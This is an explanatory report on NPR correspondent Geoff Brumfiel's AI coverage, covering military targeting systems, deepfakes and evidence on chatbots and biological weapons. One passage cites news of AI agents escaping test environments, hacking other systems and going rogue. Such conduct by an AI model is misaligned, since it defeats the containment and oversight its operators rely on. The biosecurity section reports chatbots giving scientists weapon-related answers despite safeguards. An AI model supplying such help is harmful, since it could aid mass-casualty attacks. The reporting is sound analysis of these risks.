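# Geoff Brumfiel's NPR reporting on AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk

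## Who is Geoff Brumfiel, and what has he reported on AI?

Geoff Brumfiel is a senior editor and correspondent on the science desk of NPR, the American public radio network. He edits coverage of science and space, and reports on science and national security, including nuclear weapons, satellites and missiles. Since early 2023 he has also reported on artificial intelligence (AI), with stories ranging from a test of ChatGPT on rocket science to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons. A search for his work found nothing on the use of AI to help make biological weapons or in the systems that control nuclear weapons, though both subjects are close to his beat.

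### Career and beat

The fullest account of Brumfiel's career is a profile that NPR member stations post, such as KSUT's *Geoff Brumfiel*. According to the profile, he was *Nature*'s Washington correspondent from 2002 to 2007, then a senior reporter for the journal in London until 2013, covering energy, space, climate and the physical sciences. He then reported on physics and space for NPR for three years, and edited its coverage of basic research and climate science from April 2016 to September 2018. In 2013 he won the Association of British Science Writers' award for news reporting for his work on the Fukushima nuclear accident. KERA's *Geoff Brumfiel* has identical text, so the two profiles count as one source. The search found no confirmation of the dates or the award from *Nature* or the association.

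Brumfiel has covered nuclear topics throughout his career. He has reported from the emptied villages around Fukushima, followed a shipment of highly enriched uranium out of Poland, and covered a change in American reactor rules in *The White House has quietly rewritten nuclear regulations raising concerns* (January 2026). He also often works with open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as commercial satellite images, social media posts and video. WNYC lists several stories from November 2023 in which he used such material to follow the Israeli ground war in Gaza. A month later, he reported on the AI that Israel's military used to choose targets there.

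Brumfiel reports other people's judgments and seldom states his own. Anyone who cites his reporting on the dangers of AI will usually be citing someone he interviewed, and how much weight the claim deserves depends on that person's expertise on the point.

### Two experiments from 2023

The earliest AI story that turned up under his byline dates from February 2, 2023, about two months after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science* (2023), NPR staff asked ChatGPT for the basic equations of rocketry and asked image generators for engine designs. Brumfiel took the results to two rocket scientists, Tiera Fletcher, who co-founded an outreach organization, and Paulo Lozano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One test was the rocket equation, which gives the change in speed that a rocket can achieve:

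Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel, and m₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Fletcher found that ChatGPT's version was missing too many variables to work. ChatGPT also got the thrust-to-weight ratio wrong, and the image programs drew engines that looked good but had no opening for the hot gas to escape. Lozano looked at about half a dozen results and called them a fail. OpenAI announced an upgrade with better mathematics that same week, but NPR tried it briefly and still found errors in important equations.

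Most of the story explains why this happened. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from text to answer questions and carry out written tasks. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, contrasted it with the software that has flown rockets since the 1960s. Programmers give that software its equations and test it until it behaves exactly as they expect. A language model instead uses patterns from millions or billions of pages to predict the next word. It will very probably answer Paris when asked for the capital of France, but it might occasionally pick another city. Brumfiel suggests that this could be why ChatGPT produced several versions of the rocket equation. The linguist Emily Bender said, "It gets things wrong, because it's not actually designed to get things right." Gary Marcus, an AI scientist, thought that more data would not fix the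 problem and that AI needed a different architecture that reasons over facts.

As a measurement this was slight. The experts saw a handful of outputs from a new product, and nobody scored them. As a forecast it has aged badly. By the autumn of 2026 Brumfiel was reporting that AI-written proofs had left mathematicians with a lot of extra homework, according to the summary that KSUT gives of the story. The 2023 piece is a fair record of early ChatGPT and a poor guide to how current models handle technical material. NPR's science podcast *Short Wave* took up the experiment again that March, in an episode by Brumfiel, Kwong and colleagues (2023), *If ChatGPT designed a rocket — would it get to space?*

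He ran the other experiment himself. *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts* (2023) describes PIGEON, a program three Stanford graduate students wrote to identify where a photograph was taken. They started from CLIP, an OpenAI system for analyzing images, and trained their version on about 500,000 Google Street View pictures. PIGEON named the right country for 95% of Street View images and could usually guess a location within about 25 miles of the correct one. It beat Trevor Rainbolt, a celebrated player of the geography game GeoGuessr, in several rounds.

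Brumfiel then gave the program five unpublished photographs from an old trip across America. It placed a Yellowstone campsite within about 35 miles of its true location and a San Francisco street within a few blocks. It placed a Wyoming landscape in Colorado, more than a hundred miles off, and mistook the Snake River Canyon in Idaho for a gorge in New Zealand. Five pictures can show that the program can handle scenes far from any road, but they are too few to establish its error rate.

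In the story, Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, fears that governments, companies and stalkers will use such tools. The students shared his concern enough to withhold their full model. Brumfiel himself says only that the technology will probably both help and harm people. He does not mention military uses, but locating a photo is also a basic step in open-source intelligence, so the program automates part of the work his war reporting depends on.

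### The Pentagon and Anthropic

His most direct reporting on American military AI came in February 2026, in two stories he co-wrote with Shannon Bond, an NPR business correspondent. NPR's *Deadline looms as Anthropic rejects Pentagon demands it remove AI safeguards* (2026), published on February 26, covered a dispute over a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for entirely autonomous weapons, such as a drone that kills without a person's approval. The Pentagon replied that it intended neither use, but that a contractor should not make that decision and must allow its model to be used "for all lawful purposes." It gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. the next day to agree.

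Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed to an oddity in the Pentagon's threats. The Pentagon proposed to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation traditionally meant for technology from foreign adversaries, but also to compel the company's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which implied that the company it considered dangerous was also essential.

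Anthropic did not give way. NHPR's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026) reports that about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Shortly after the deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the supply chain label, and Anthropic promised to fight it in court. Within hours, OpenAI had a deal for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, terms close to what Anthropic had asked for.

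Anthropic argued in part that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Neither of the two outside experts in the stories addressed that claim. Gertz spoke about the law and the government's leverage. Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, spoke about procurement. He explained that contractors rarely dictate how the military uses their products because the Pentagon would then have to negotiate every use in every contract. The stories are good evidence of what each side demanded, but their only evidence on whether a language model can safely control a weapon is a claim by Anthropic, which makes such models.

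The dispute also involves two terms common in discussions of military AI. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before a system carries it out; an entirely autonomous weapon acts without one. A decision-support system sorts information and recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) applies the second term to the Maven Smart System, software that helped American forces choose targets in Iran and the weapons to hit them with. A rule against autonomous weapons does not cover such a system, however much its users rely on its recommendations.

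### A dated list of his AI stories

No single list covers all his work, and the lists that member stations keep have gaps. WNYC's entries run from November 2023 to April 2024. KUOW's *Geoff Brumfiel* covers the summer of 2024 up to early September. KUOW's next entries begin about eleven months later, in August 2025, and run until around November. They resume in March 2026 with the war in Iran. KVCR's *Stories by Geoff Brumfiel* covers May to August, and KSUT's entries cover the autumn. The KUOW and KSUT entries are undated, so the dates below for those stories are estimates based on news events at the time. The exception is *OpenAI's Sora app may be going away* (2026), for which a separate page gives the day.

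| Date | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2023 | Rocket scientists judge ChatGPT and image generators | Brumfiel |
| March 22, 2023 | *Short Wave* episode on the same experiment | Brumfiel and colleagues |
| November 2 and 4, 2023 | AI that recognizes individual geese by their faces | WNYC |
| December 2023 | Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza | NPR |
| December 19, 2023 | PIGEON and the location of photographs | Brumfiel |
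| December 28, 2023 | Year-end science review that took in AI, with Regina Barber | WNYC |
| Summer 2024 | Research finding that AI made amateur writers' stories more creative but lowered the creativity of the group | KUOW |
| August 2025 | Polish study suggesting that doctors grew worse at spotting abnormalities in colonoscopies after relying on AI | KUOW |
| August or September 2025 | A company's AI-generated Bible content | KUOW |
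| About October 2025 | Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and AI-made social media | KUOW |
| February 26, 2026 | Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, with Bond | NPR |
| February 27–28, 2026 | The ban on Anthropic and OpenAI's deal, with Bond | NHPR |
| March 25, 2026 | The end of the Sora app | Brumfiel |
| March and April 2026 | Plans for data centers in space | KUOW |
| June 10, 2026 | Tech millionaires' claim, with little direct evidence, that China funds opposition to data centers | KVCR |
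| Autumn 2026 | A plan for more than 450 reactors in Utah to power a data center project; AI chips in orbit; AI-written mathematical proofs | KSUT |

Weapons are a small part of Brumfiel's reporting on AI. He has written more often about how AI affects what people see and believe, and lately about the electricity it needs, where his knowledge of reactors and rockets is useful.

It is unclear whether Brumfiel belongs to NPR's AI team. *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (Sánchez, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an *All Things Considered* item from October 10, 2026, describes that team's work. Brumfiel is not among the four people credited, but the credits are not a list of the team's members, and no one is named in the published summary. Other NPR journalists covered some of the year's big AI safety stories. *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning of how unpredictable the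 technology can be* (Ruwitch, 2026), by a China correspondent on the international desk, covers AI agents that got out of test zones and hacked other systems. In September, WNMU-FM (2026) carried an interview in which another reporter, Jingnan, described how more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue over several months.

### Subjects the search did not turn up

The search found no story by Brumfiel on AI and biological weapons. WNYC lists the two closest pieces, both from April 2020, but they are about virus researchers who doubted that the coronavirus had escaped from a laboratory, not about AI.

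Discussions of AI and biological weapons distinguish chatbots from biological design tools, which are AI models that learn from biological data such as protein or gene sequences and propose new designs. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and Tsang, 2024), a study for the American intelligence services, treats the two separately. A chatbot might help a novice follow a known recipe, while a design tool might help an expert make something new.

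Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other resources, such as a web search. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that a chatbot explained how to plan a massacre to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist testing it for its maker. Skeptics answer that much of such information is already online, in which case an alarming transcript may represent little uplift. They also point to tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID response and has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, is more worried. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), he says that only "a very small tweak" separates work on gene therapies from making a virus more harmful. The same article reports that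 experts disagree about how large the risk of a catastrophic laboratory accident is.

A search for Brumfiel's work on AI in nuclear command and control also found none. Nuclear command and control comprises the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The only NPR result was NPR (2023), in which the host Steve Inskeep, not Brumfiel, interviews the co-author of a book on threats to the United States.

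Launch authority is only one place where AI could enter such a system. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, expects it first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that only humans should decide on a launch, and cites the agreement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, raises the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient (NTI, 2025). This concern makes sense if the person deciding on a launch has to rely on software reports to judge an attack.

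Brumfiel may still have covered one or both subjects. The station lists would miss any story from the eleven months after September 2024, and a headline and one-line summary may not mention everything a story discusses. He is also an editor, and bylines don't name a story's editor.

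## What did he report about AI and open-source evidence in war?

*Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), published on December 14, 2023, is Brumfiel's main story on AI in combat. It describes the Gospel, a system that proposes targets to the Israeli military. Most of his other war reporting uses open-source intelligence, which can show what a strike destroyed but rarely why the attacker chose it. Since January 2026, he has also covered AI-generated images that make such evidence harder to trust.

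### The Gospel

When the story ran, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza since the Hamas attack of October 7. The air force had hit more than 3,500 sites since a truce broke down on December 1. The military said AI selected many of its targets in real time and that the Gospel found enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The military did not respond directly to NPR's questions, so Brumfiel relied on its public statements, press reports and six outside experts.

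Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed the Gospel, which won an innovation award in 2020. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, said it is the last in a series of programs. The earlier ones gather and classify intelligence. The Gospel then recommends a target, such as a fighter, a rocket launcher or a command post, and a human analyst decides whether to pass it on. The military described the same procedure in a blog post on November 2. Approved targets go to the air force and navy, and to ground commanders through a phone app called Pillar of Fire.

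Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the U.S. and Israel, thought the system probably drew on phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensors. Brumfiel could not establish how many of its suggestions had led to strikes, and he gave no error rate.

Mimran estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its companion programs could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is 50 to 120 times as fast, so Brumfiel's "at least 50 times faster" is correct arithmetic, but it depends on one man's estimate. The pace of strikes rose much less. Israel said it hit 1,500 targets in the 2021 Gaza conflict, about 200 of them from the Gospel, and its daily rate in 2023 was a little more than double the 2021 rate. The increase is a poor measure of what the AI contributed,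 because aircraft, bombs and the time needed to approve a strike also limit how many targets a military can hit, and the 2023 war had much broader aims.

### What the experts disagreed about

Robert Ashley, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, made the military case for such systems. He said that algorithms sort intelligence far faster than people can, and that a commander who decides faster than the enemy has an enormous advantage. Anthony King, a professor of defense and security studies at the University of Exeter, added that most modern militaries are shrinking and need technology to make up for it. He thought Gaza might be the first place where a military had used AI-generated targets on a large scale, and he expected autonomous weapons to follow.

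Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director of AI assurance at the security firm Trail of Bits, was concerned about accuracy. She said that AI systems draw statistical correlations from old data rather than reason from evidence, and have a record of high error rates in work that demands precision. In her view, using them to automate target selection comes close to indiscriminate targeting. Khlaaf specializes in software safety, but she based her argument on AI in general and had no measurements of the Gospel. Ashley did not answer her. He declined to discuss any particular American tool, and his point about speed would hold even if the targets were wrong.

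The most specific evidence of a flaw came from Misztal, whose organization is friendly to the Israeli military. Its report on the 2021 conflict found that the Gospel's developers had many examples of targets but lacked examples of things analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had not kept them. A program trained this way has little basis for recognizing a harmless site that resembles a target. Misztal hoped the military had since fixed the problem, but nobody in the story could confirm that it had.

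He also stressed that an analyst reviews what the system flags. The military said it was striking as many as 250 targets a day, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist and professor emeritus at Lancaster University who studies military technology, doubted that reviews at that pace allow much real judgment. Mimran, who knew the work from the inside, thought that analysts under pressure would tend to accept the machine's advice whether or not it was right, which researchers call automation bias. Khlaaf said that if a recommendation turns out to be wrong, it is unclear whether the analyst, the programmers or the officers who gathered the data should answer for it.

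Suchman also challenged the military's claim of minimal harm to civilians by pointing to the devastation, which outsiders could check better than anything else in the dispute. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 18,000 dead, most of them women and children. Corey Scher of the CUNY Graduate Center and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University had used satellite data to estimate that one in three buildings was damaged or destroyed. Undark's *In Gaza, Satellites Show 157,200 Damaged or Destroyed Buildings* (2024) gave a later, higher count. These figures make the claim of minimal harm hard to believe, but they can't show how much of the harm came from the Gospel's mistakes and how much commanders knew about and accepted.

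The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call went further, alleging that the military used the Gospel to manufacture targets so that it could keep bombing at an enormous rate and punish the population. Brumfiel told readers that NPR had not verified the allegation. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, discussed the investigation in WBUR's *Looking at Israel's use of AI to select targets* (2023). Months later, +972 described another system, Lavender, which picks out individual people. According to Vox's *How AI tells Israel who to bomb*, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 suspected militants as targets, and +972's sources put the share of errors at about 10%. That figure does not apply to the Gospel.

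Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the British defense institute RUSI, questioned whether the Gospel produces finished targets at all, as both its defenders and critics assumed. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Sylvia argues that such a program would have to combine many kinds of data, judge how reliable each item is and perhaps estimate civilian casualties, which would put it far ahead of any other military system in use. Commanders would probably want several people to check its output, which would cancel some of the time saved. Sylvia thinks it more likely that software finds patterns in the intelligence and marks areas of interest, and people then create the targets.

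Sylvia's argument rests on plausibility, without inside evidence, and Sylvia accepts that a more capable system may be technically possible. Still, it is a good reason not to attribute the 50-fold figure to a machine working alone. The argument also bears on Khlaaf's question about responsibility. Sylvia points out that military lawyers must sign off on every target and concludes that human operators knowingly approved every strike, including the expected casualties. If so, the military can't blame a faulty program. But Sylvia assumes that Israel knew almost everything about conditions at each target, which is a strong claim about intelligence services that had failed to prevent the October 7 attack.

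### Maven and the Minab school strike

Brumfiel's 2023 story named Project Maven as an American counterpart to the Gospel. Maven was then mainly a set of tools for searching satellite imagery, but by 2026 it had grown into the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. In the same program, the user picks a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Users can also question the data in ordinary language through Claude, the model at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

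Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, close to the average of about 320 in Gaza up to the date of Brumfiel's story. The CSIS analysts say Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but their evidence covers speed and staffing, not mistakes.

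One of the first day's strikes destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian state media reported 165 deaths. In NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), Brumfiel reported that images from the commercial company Planet showed the attack had also hit a clinic and other buildings in and around a neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound. Scher, Van Den Hoek and Jeffrey Lewis, a Middlebury College professor who specializes in satellite imagery, confirmed the strike points. Older images showed that the school had once been part of the base and was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Lewis inferred that the strike was precise and probably American, and that planners might have failed to update an old target list.

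An earlier version, *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive* (Brumfiel and Hurt, 2026), contains a warning that the images were low-resolution. The later version lacks this warning, although it matters to anyone judging the evidence. The earlier version also placed Minab in southwestern Iran. NPR corrected this to southeastern, and "west" also became "east" in a quotation in which Lewis reasoned from the town's location.

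The main findings have held up. Brumfiel later reported in NPR's *How governments have tried to hide information about the Iran war online* (2026) that the United States took responsibility for the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) did its own check using 14 videos and photographs from the scene and about 40 public satellite images from the past 25 years. The school was not hard to identify, since satellite images showed its brightly colored walls as early as 2018 and its website had photographs of pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. This supports Lewis's explanation, because current public information would have exposed the mistake.

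Brumfiel's analysis did not mention AI, and satellite images could not have shown whether it played a part. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still did not mark the school as civilian, and that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. However, officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) writes that the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed, although the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause.

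Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Both could be right. If a program ranks targets from an out-of-date database and a hurried officer approves the list, the data, the software and the person all contribute to the failure. To settle how much the AI mattered, investigators would need to publish what Maven displayed about the school and how long anyone spent checking it. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but they were still unpublished in late October.

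If Bloomberg's account is correct, Minab is close to what Mimran and Suchman feared in 2023. It also fits King's complaint, in a 2025 book quoted by Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), that writers on military AI fixate on the technology and ignore the organizations that use it.

### How he uses open-source evidence

Brumfiel explained the strengths and limits of open-source intelligence in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Experts worry about the accuracy of online posts depicting the war* (Brumfiel, 2022), Lewis recalls how his team saw the invasion begin. Satellite images had shown a Russian armored unit lined up on a road near Belgorod. When the team asked Google Maps how long the drive to the border would take, it showed a traffic jam at three in the morning, starting exactly where the unit was. Because the locations matched, the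 team concluded that the column was moving, about an hour before Vladimir Putin announced the offensive.

Brumfiel described the limits of satellite imagery in NPR's *4 reasons why social media can give a skewed account* (2022). An imaging satellite circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and photographs a narrow strip, so it can capture a given place only once a day. Satellites that take sharper pictures cover less ground, and ordinary cameras can't see through clouds. As a result, satellites are good for watching an air base or a city but often miss troops on the move. Much of this came from Robert Cardillo, a former director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who was by then an executive at Planet.

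Popular social media posts are a poor sample of a war. A TikTok video of a woman starting a Russian armored vehicle got more than 7 million views, and many people thought Ukrainians had captured the vehicle. The woman was a Russian mechanic who had filmed herself before the invasion. Brumfiel said on the radio that she made the video weeks before the war, but wrote online that she made it about a year before, citing a Reuters fact check both times. Verification solves only part of this problem. Lewis noted that a clip of ten destroyed tanks shows a small fraction of Russia's force, which is true even if the clip is real.

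In November 2023 Brumfiel applied these methods to Israel's ground war. For NPR's *Satellites and social media offer hints about Israel's ground war strategy* (2023), he combined several kinds of evidence:

- A Planet image from October 30 showed dozens of tanks and other armored vehicles on the northern edge of Gaza City.
- Another, from October 31, showed about two dozen armored vehicles near the main road to the south. A video from the day before appeared to show a tank engaging a civilian vehicle on one of the main north-south roads.
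- A European Space Agency image from November 1 contained signs of Israeli armor within three-quarters of a mile of the coast.

Together these showed that Israeli forces had nearly cut the city off, and the military then announced that it had done so. Sean MacFarland, a retired American general, estimated from the images that a brigade of several thousand troops was operating in the northwest. Gian Gentile, a historian at the Rand Corporation and retired colonel, said that occupying the city would take several divisions, each made up of several brigades. The experts concluded that Israel was more likely to surround the city and raid it. The images are good evidence of where the vehicles were, but the conclusion about Israel's plan is an inference based on the officers' experience and the assumption that no large reinforcements were on the way.

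Brumfiel had less direct evidence when he wrote that Israeli troops appeared to be operating under rules that allowed significant civilian casualties. In the radio version, *Open source analysis gives clues on Israel's ground war in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), he said he was judging from social media. Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator, supported him by citing an airstrike on the Jabalia refugee camp. Photographs of that strike showed injured civilians and a crater consistent with a collapsed tunnel, but they could not establish what orders the pilots had or what casualties their commanders expected.

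He was more cautious a week later in NPR's *Satellite images show Israeli forces hold ground around Gaza City's water facilities* (2023). Planet images from November 6 showed armored vehicles around a desalination plant and beside a sewage works. Others showed vehicles in school courtyards. The military declined to comment. Garlasco said that occupying such places is not necessarily illegal, although destroying essential water facilities would be.

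The method also depends on companies that can withhold their images. Scientific American reported that Planet was delaying high-resolution pictures of Gaza by 30 days. NPR reported in April 2026 that during the Iran war, Planet first imposed a two-week delay and then stopped releasing recent images of the Middle East, after the American government asked satellite companies to withhold them. Planet called its decision voluntary, but nearly 60% of its revenue in the previous quarter came from defense and intelligence contracts. Researchers turned to lower-resolution public satellites, and the investigative group Bellingcat built a tool for finding damage in radar data.

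### AI-generated images in conflicts

The 2022 Ukraine story included a crude deepfake video in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their weapons. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness was more worried that once people know fakes exist, anyone can dismiss a real video as false and leave others to prove it is genuine. He called this the liar's dividend.

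By January 2026 the fakes were better and far more numerous. In *How AI-generated content increased disinformation after Maduro's removal* (Brumfiel, 2026), he traced two videos of Venezuelans celebrating the American capture of Nicolás Maduro. One, with a million views, came from OpenAI's video generator Sora. The other, which Elon Musk reposted, reached 5 million views and came from a TikTok account that had previously made AI fan art of a cartoon. Hany Farid, who studies AI-generated content at the University of California, Berkeley, thought there was probably more fake material than real about the event, though he said it was hard to quantify. *The New York Times* found more than 110 separate AI fakes in the first two weeks of the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

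In July, Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users create an AI-generated satellite image of any place by typing a description. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that NPR easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol complex. The tool refused none of the scenes that the open-source researcher Henk van Ess tried, including a bomb crater at a Gaza hospital. Though few, these trials showed that Google's filters let through false images of major news events. Google withdrew the feature a day after announcing it.

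Google defended itself by saying that other Google Earth users could not see the generated images and that each image carried a watermark, as Axios also reported in *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). Other Google tools can detect the watermark, but that helps only if someone who sees a screenshot thinks to check it. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, expected governments to dismiss more real satellite images as fake, the same danger Gregory had described four years earlier.

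During the Iran war, Iranian media circulated fake images of damage to an American base in Bahrain, apparently made with Google's imagery and AI. Real satellite pictures later showed that the base was damaged, but not in the way the fakes depicted.

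## Has he reported on AI and biological weapons, and what does the evidence show?

A non-exhaustive search found no story or broadcast by Brumfiel on AI and biological weapons, whether about chatbots or biological design tools. Katia Riddle (2026) covered AI-designed viruses for NPR in August 2026. The closest Brumfiel has come is a 2023 story about scientists who use a design tool to make medicines.

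### His visit to a protein lab

Brumfiel's story, which Michigan Public carried as *New proteins, better batteries*, ran on October 12, 2023, as the U.S. National Academies opened a two-day meeting on AI in science. Brumfiel visited a University of Washington laboratory where David Baker leads about 200 scientists who design proteins, the molecules that build muscle, digest food and fight viruses. Amino acids can combine into a nearly infinite number of proteins, and the lab used to test more than 100,000 designs to find one that did a particular job. Baker compared this to trying a bucketful of keys in a lock.

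The lab's new tool was a diffusion model, the same kind of AI that generates pictures. It starts from random noise and gradually adjusts it into what the user asked for, in this case a protein of a certain shape. Shape largely determines what a protein does, so the lab could now design a protein to fit its target. Susana Vazquez-Torres, a graduate student, had started work on snakebite treatments that February and already had candidate drugs. Brumfiel also described the visit on NPR's *Short Wave*, in *How AI is speeding up scientific discoveries*.

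Nobody in the story mentions weapons. WFDD's *New proteins, better batteries* includes the radio version, in which another student, Jeremiah Sims, says the lab could quickly design proteins to defend against a new virus or toxin. Leaving out weapons is understandable because the story was about whether AI speeds up research, but biosecurity researchers were already writing about the misuse of such tools.

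### Two kinds of tool, two kinds of user

Sandbrink, a researcher at the University of Oxford, had published an article in June 2023 on how the risks of chatbots differ from those of biological design tools (Sandbrink, 2023). Sandbrink worried that chatbots could enable more people to attempt an attack, by supplying some of the knowledge that earlier weapons efforts lacked and later by coaching people through laboratory work. The concern about design tools was that they could make the worst possible attack more harmful.

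CSET, a Georgetown University research center, made a similar distinction in an analysis of the tools available in autumn 2023. It pointed out that trained scientists do not need AI to produce a known pathogen. A design tool could save them laboratory work by picking out the most promising candidates to test, and it could help them design something more dangerous than they could already make.

Experts disagree about which risk matters more. In June 2025 OpenAI was mostly worried about novices. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some successors of its o3 model to give people with no background in biology meaningful help with threats that experts already know well. He said AI was not yet creating entirely new threats. The Decoder's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass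 destruction* (2025), written by bioterrorism researchers, takes nearly the opposite view and argues that specialized life-science tools deserve more attention than chatbots.

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is concerned about governments. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he rejected the common saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist. He argued that engineers have made materials far stronger than any found in nature, and that AI might likewise help a state such as Russia build something worse than any natural disease. The comparison shows that nature sets no upper limit, but it doesn't show how close anyone is to building such a weapon.

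### What tests of chatbots have found

RAND, an American research organization, published the best-known early experiment in 2024. Twelve teams spent 80 hours each planning a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large benefit, and its chatbots dated from 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Because the teams only wrote plans, it also could not show whether anyone would have managed the laboratory work.

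The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, was closer to laboratory work. It has 322 questions, with images, about practical problems in virology, written to cover knowledge that textbooks leave out. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports that even the older GPT-4o did better than most of them.

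This is strong evidence that chatbots knew a great deal about laboratory work by early 2025, and later models have improved. It is weaker evidence about what a novice could do with their help. Virologists who got fewer than a quarter of the questions right still run working laboratories, so the test must leave out much of what makes them competent.

AI companies acted on such results before their meaning was settled. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because of concerns about weapons. In a post on why it tests for AI-assisted biological attacks, the company called them a "low-probability/high-impact" scenario. On that reasoning, a company should add safeguards while the evidence is still uncertain, because an attack could happen before there is proof.

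### The transcripts and the five cases

The most widely read evidence is a set of transcripts that scientists gave to *The New York Times* in April 2026. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* counts more than a dozen exchanges. Stanford microbiologist David Relman contributed one from a product that was unreleased when he tested it. Several others came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has warned about synthetic biology for years. Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, reports that ChatGPT explained to Esvelt how to spread an agent over a city, Google's Gemini ranked diseases by the damage they could do to livestock industries, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. Esvelt considered some other answers too dangerous to share.

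The companies replied that many of the tests used older models, that newer ones would refuse the most serious requests, and that the answers would not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Experts found technical errors in one long answer that resembled a laboratory protocol, according to a summary by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Others cautioned that chatbots alone do not make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

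The transcripts show that safeguards failed in these conversations. They are weak evidence of uplift, because the person asking the questions was an expert who could tell a useful answer from a useless one. A novice might not know what to ask, or might follow a wrong answer for weeks. A demonstration at the White House in spring 2023 had the same weakness. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a box of test tubes whose contents could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Officials learned that the information and ingredients were within reach, but Casagrande had far more expertise than a typical user.

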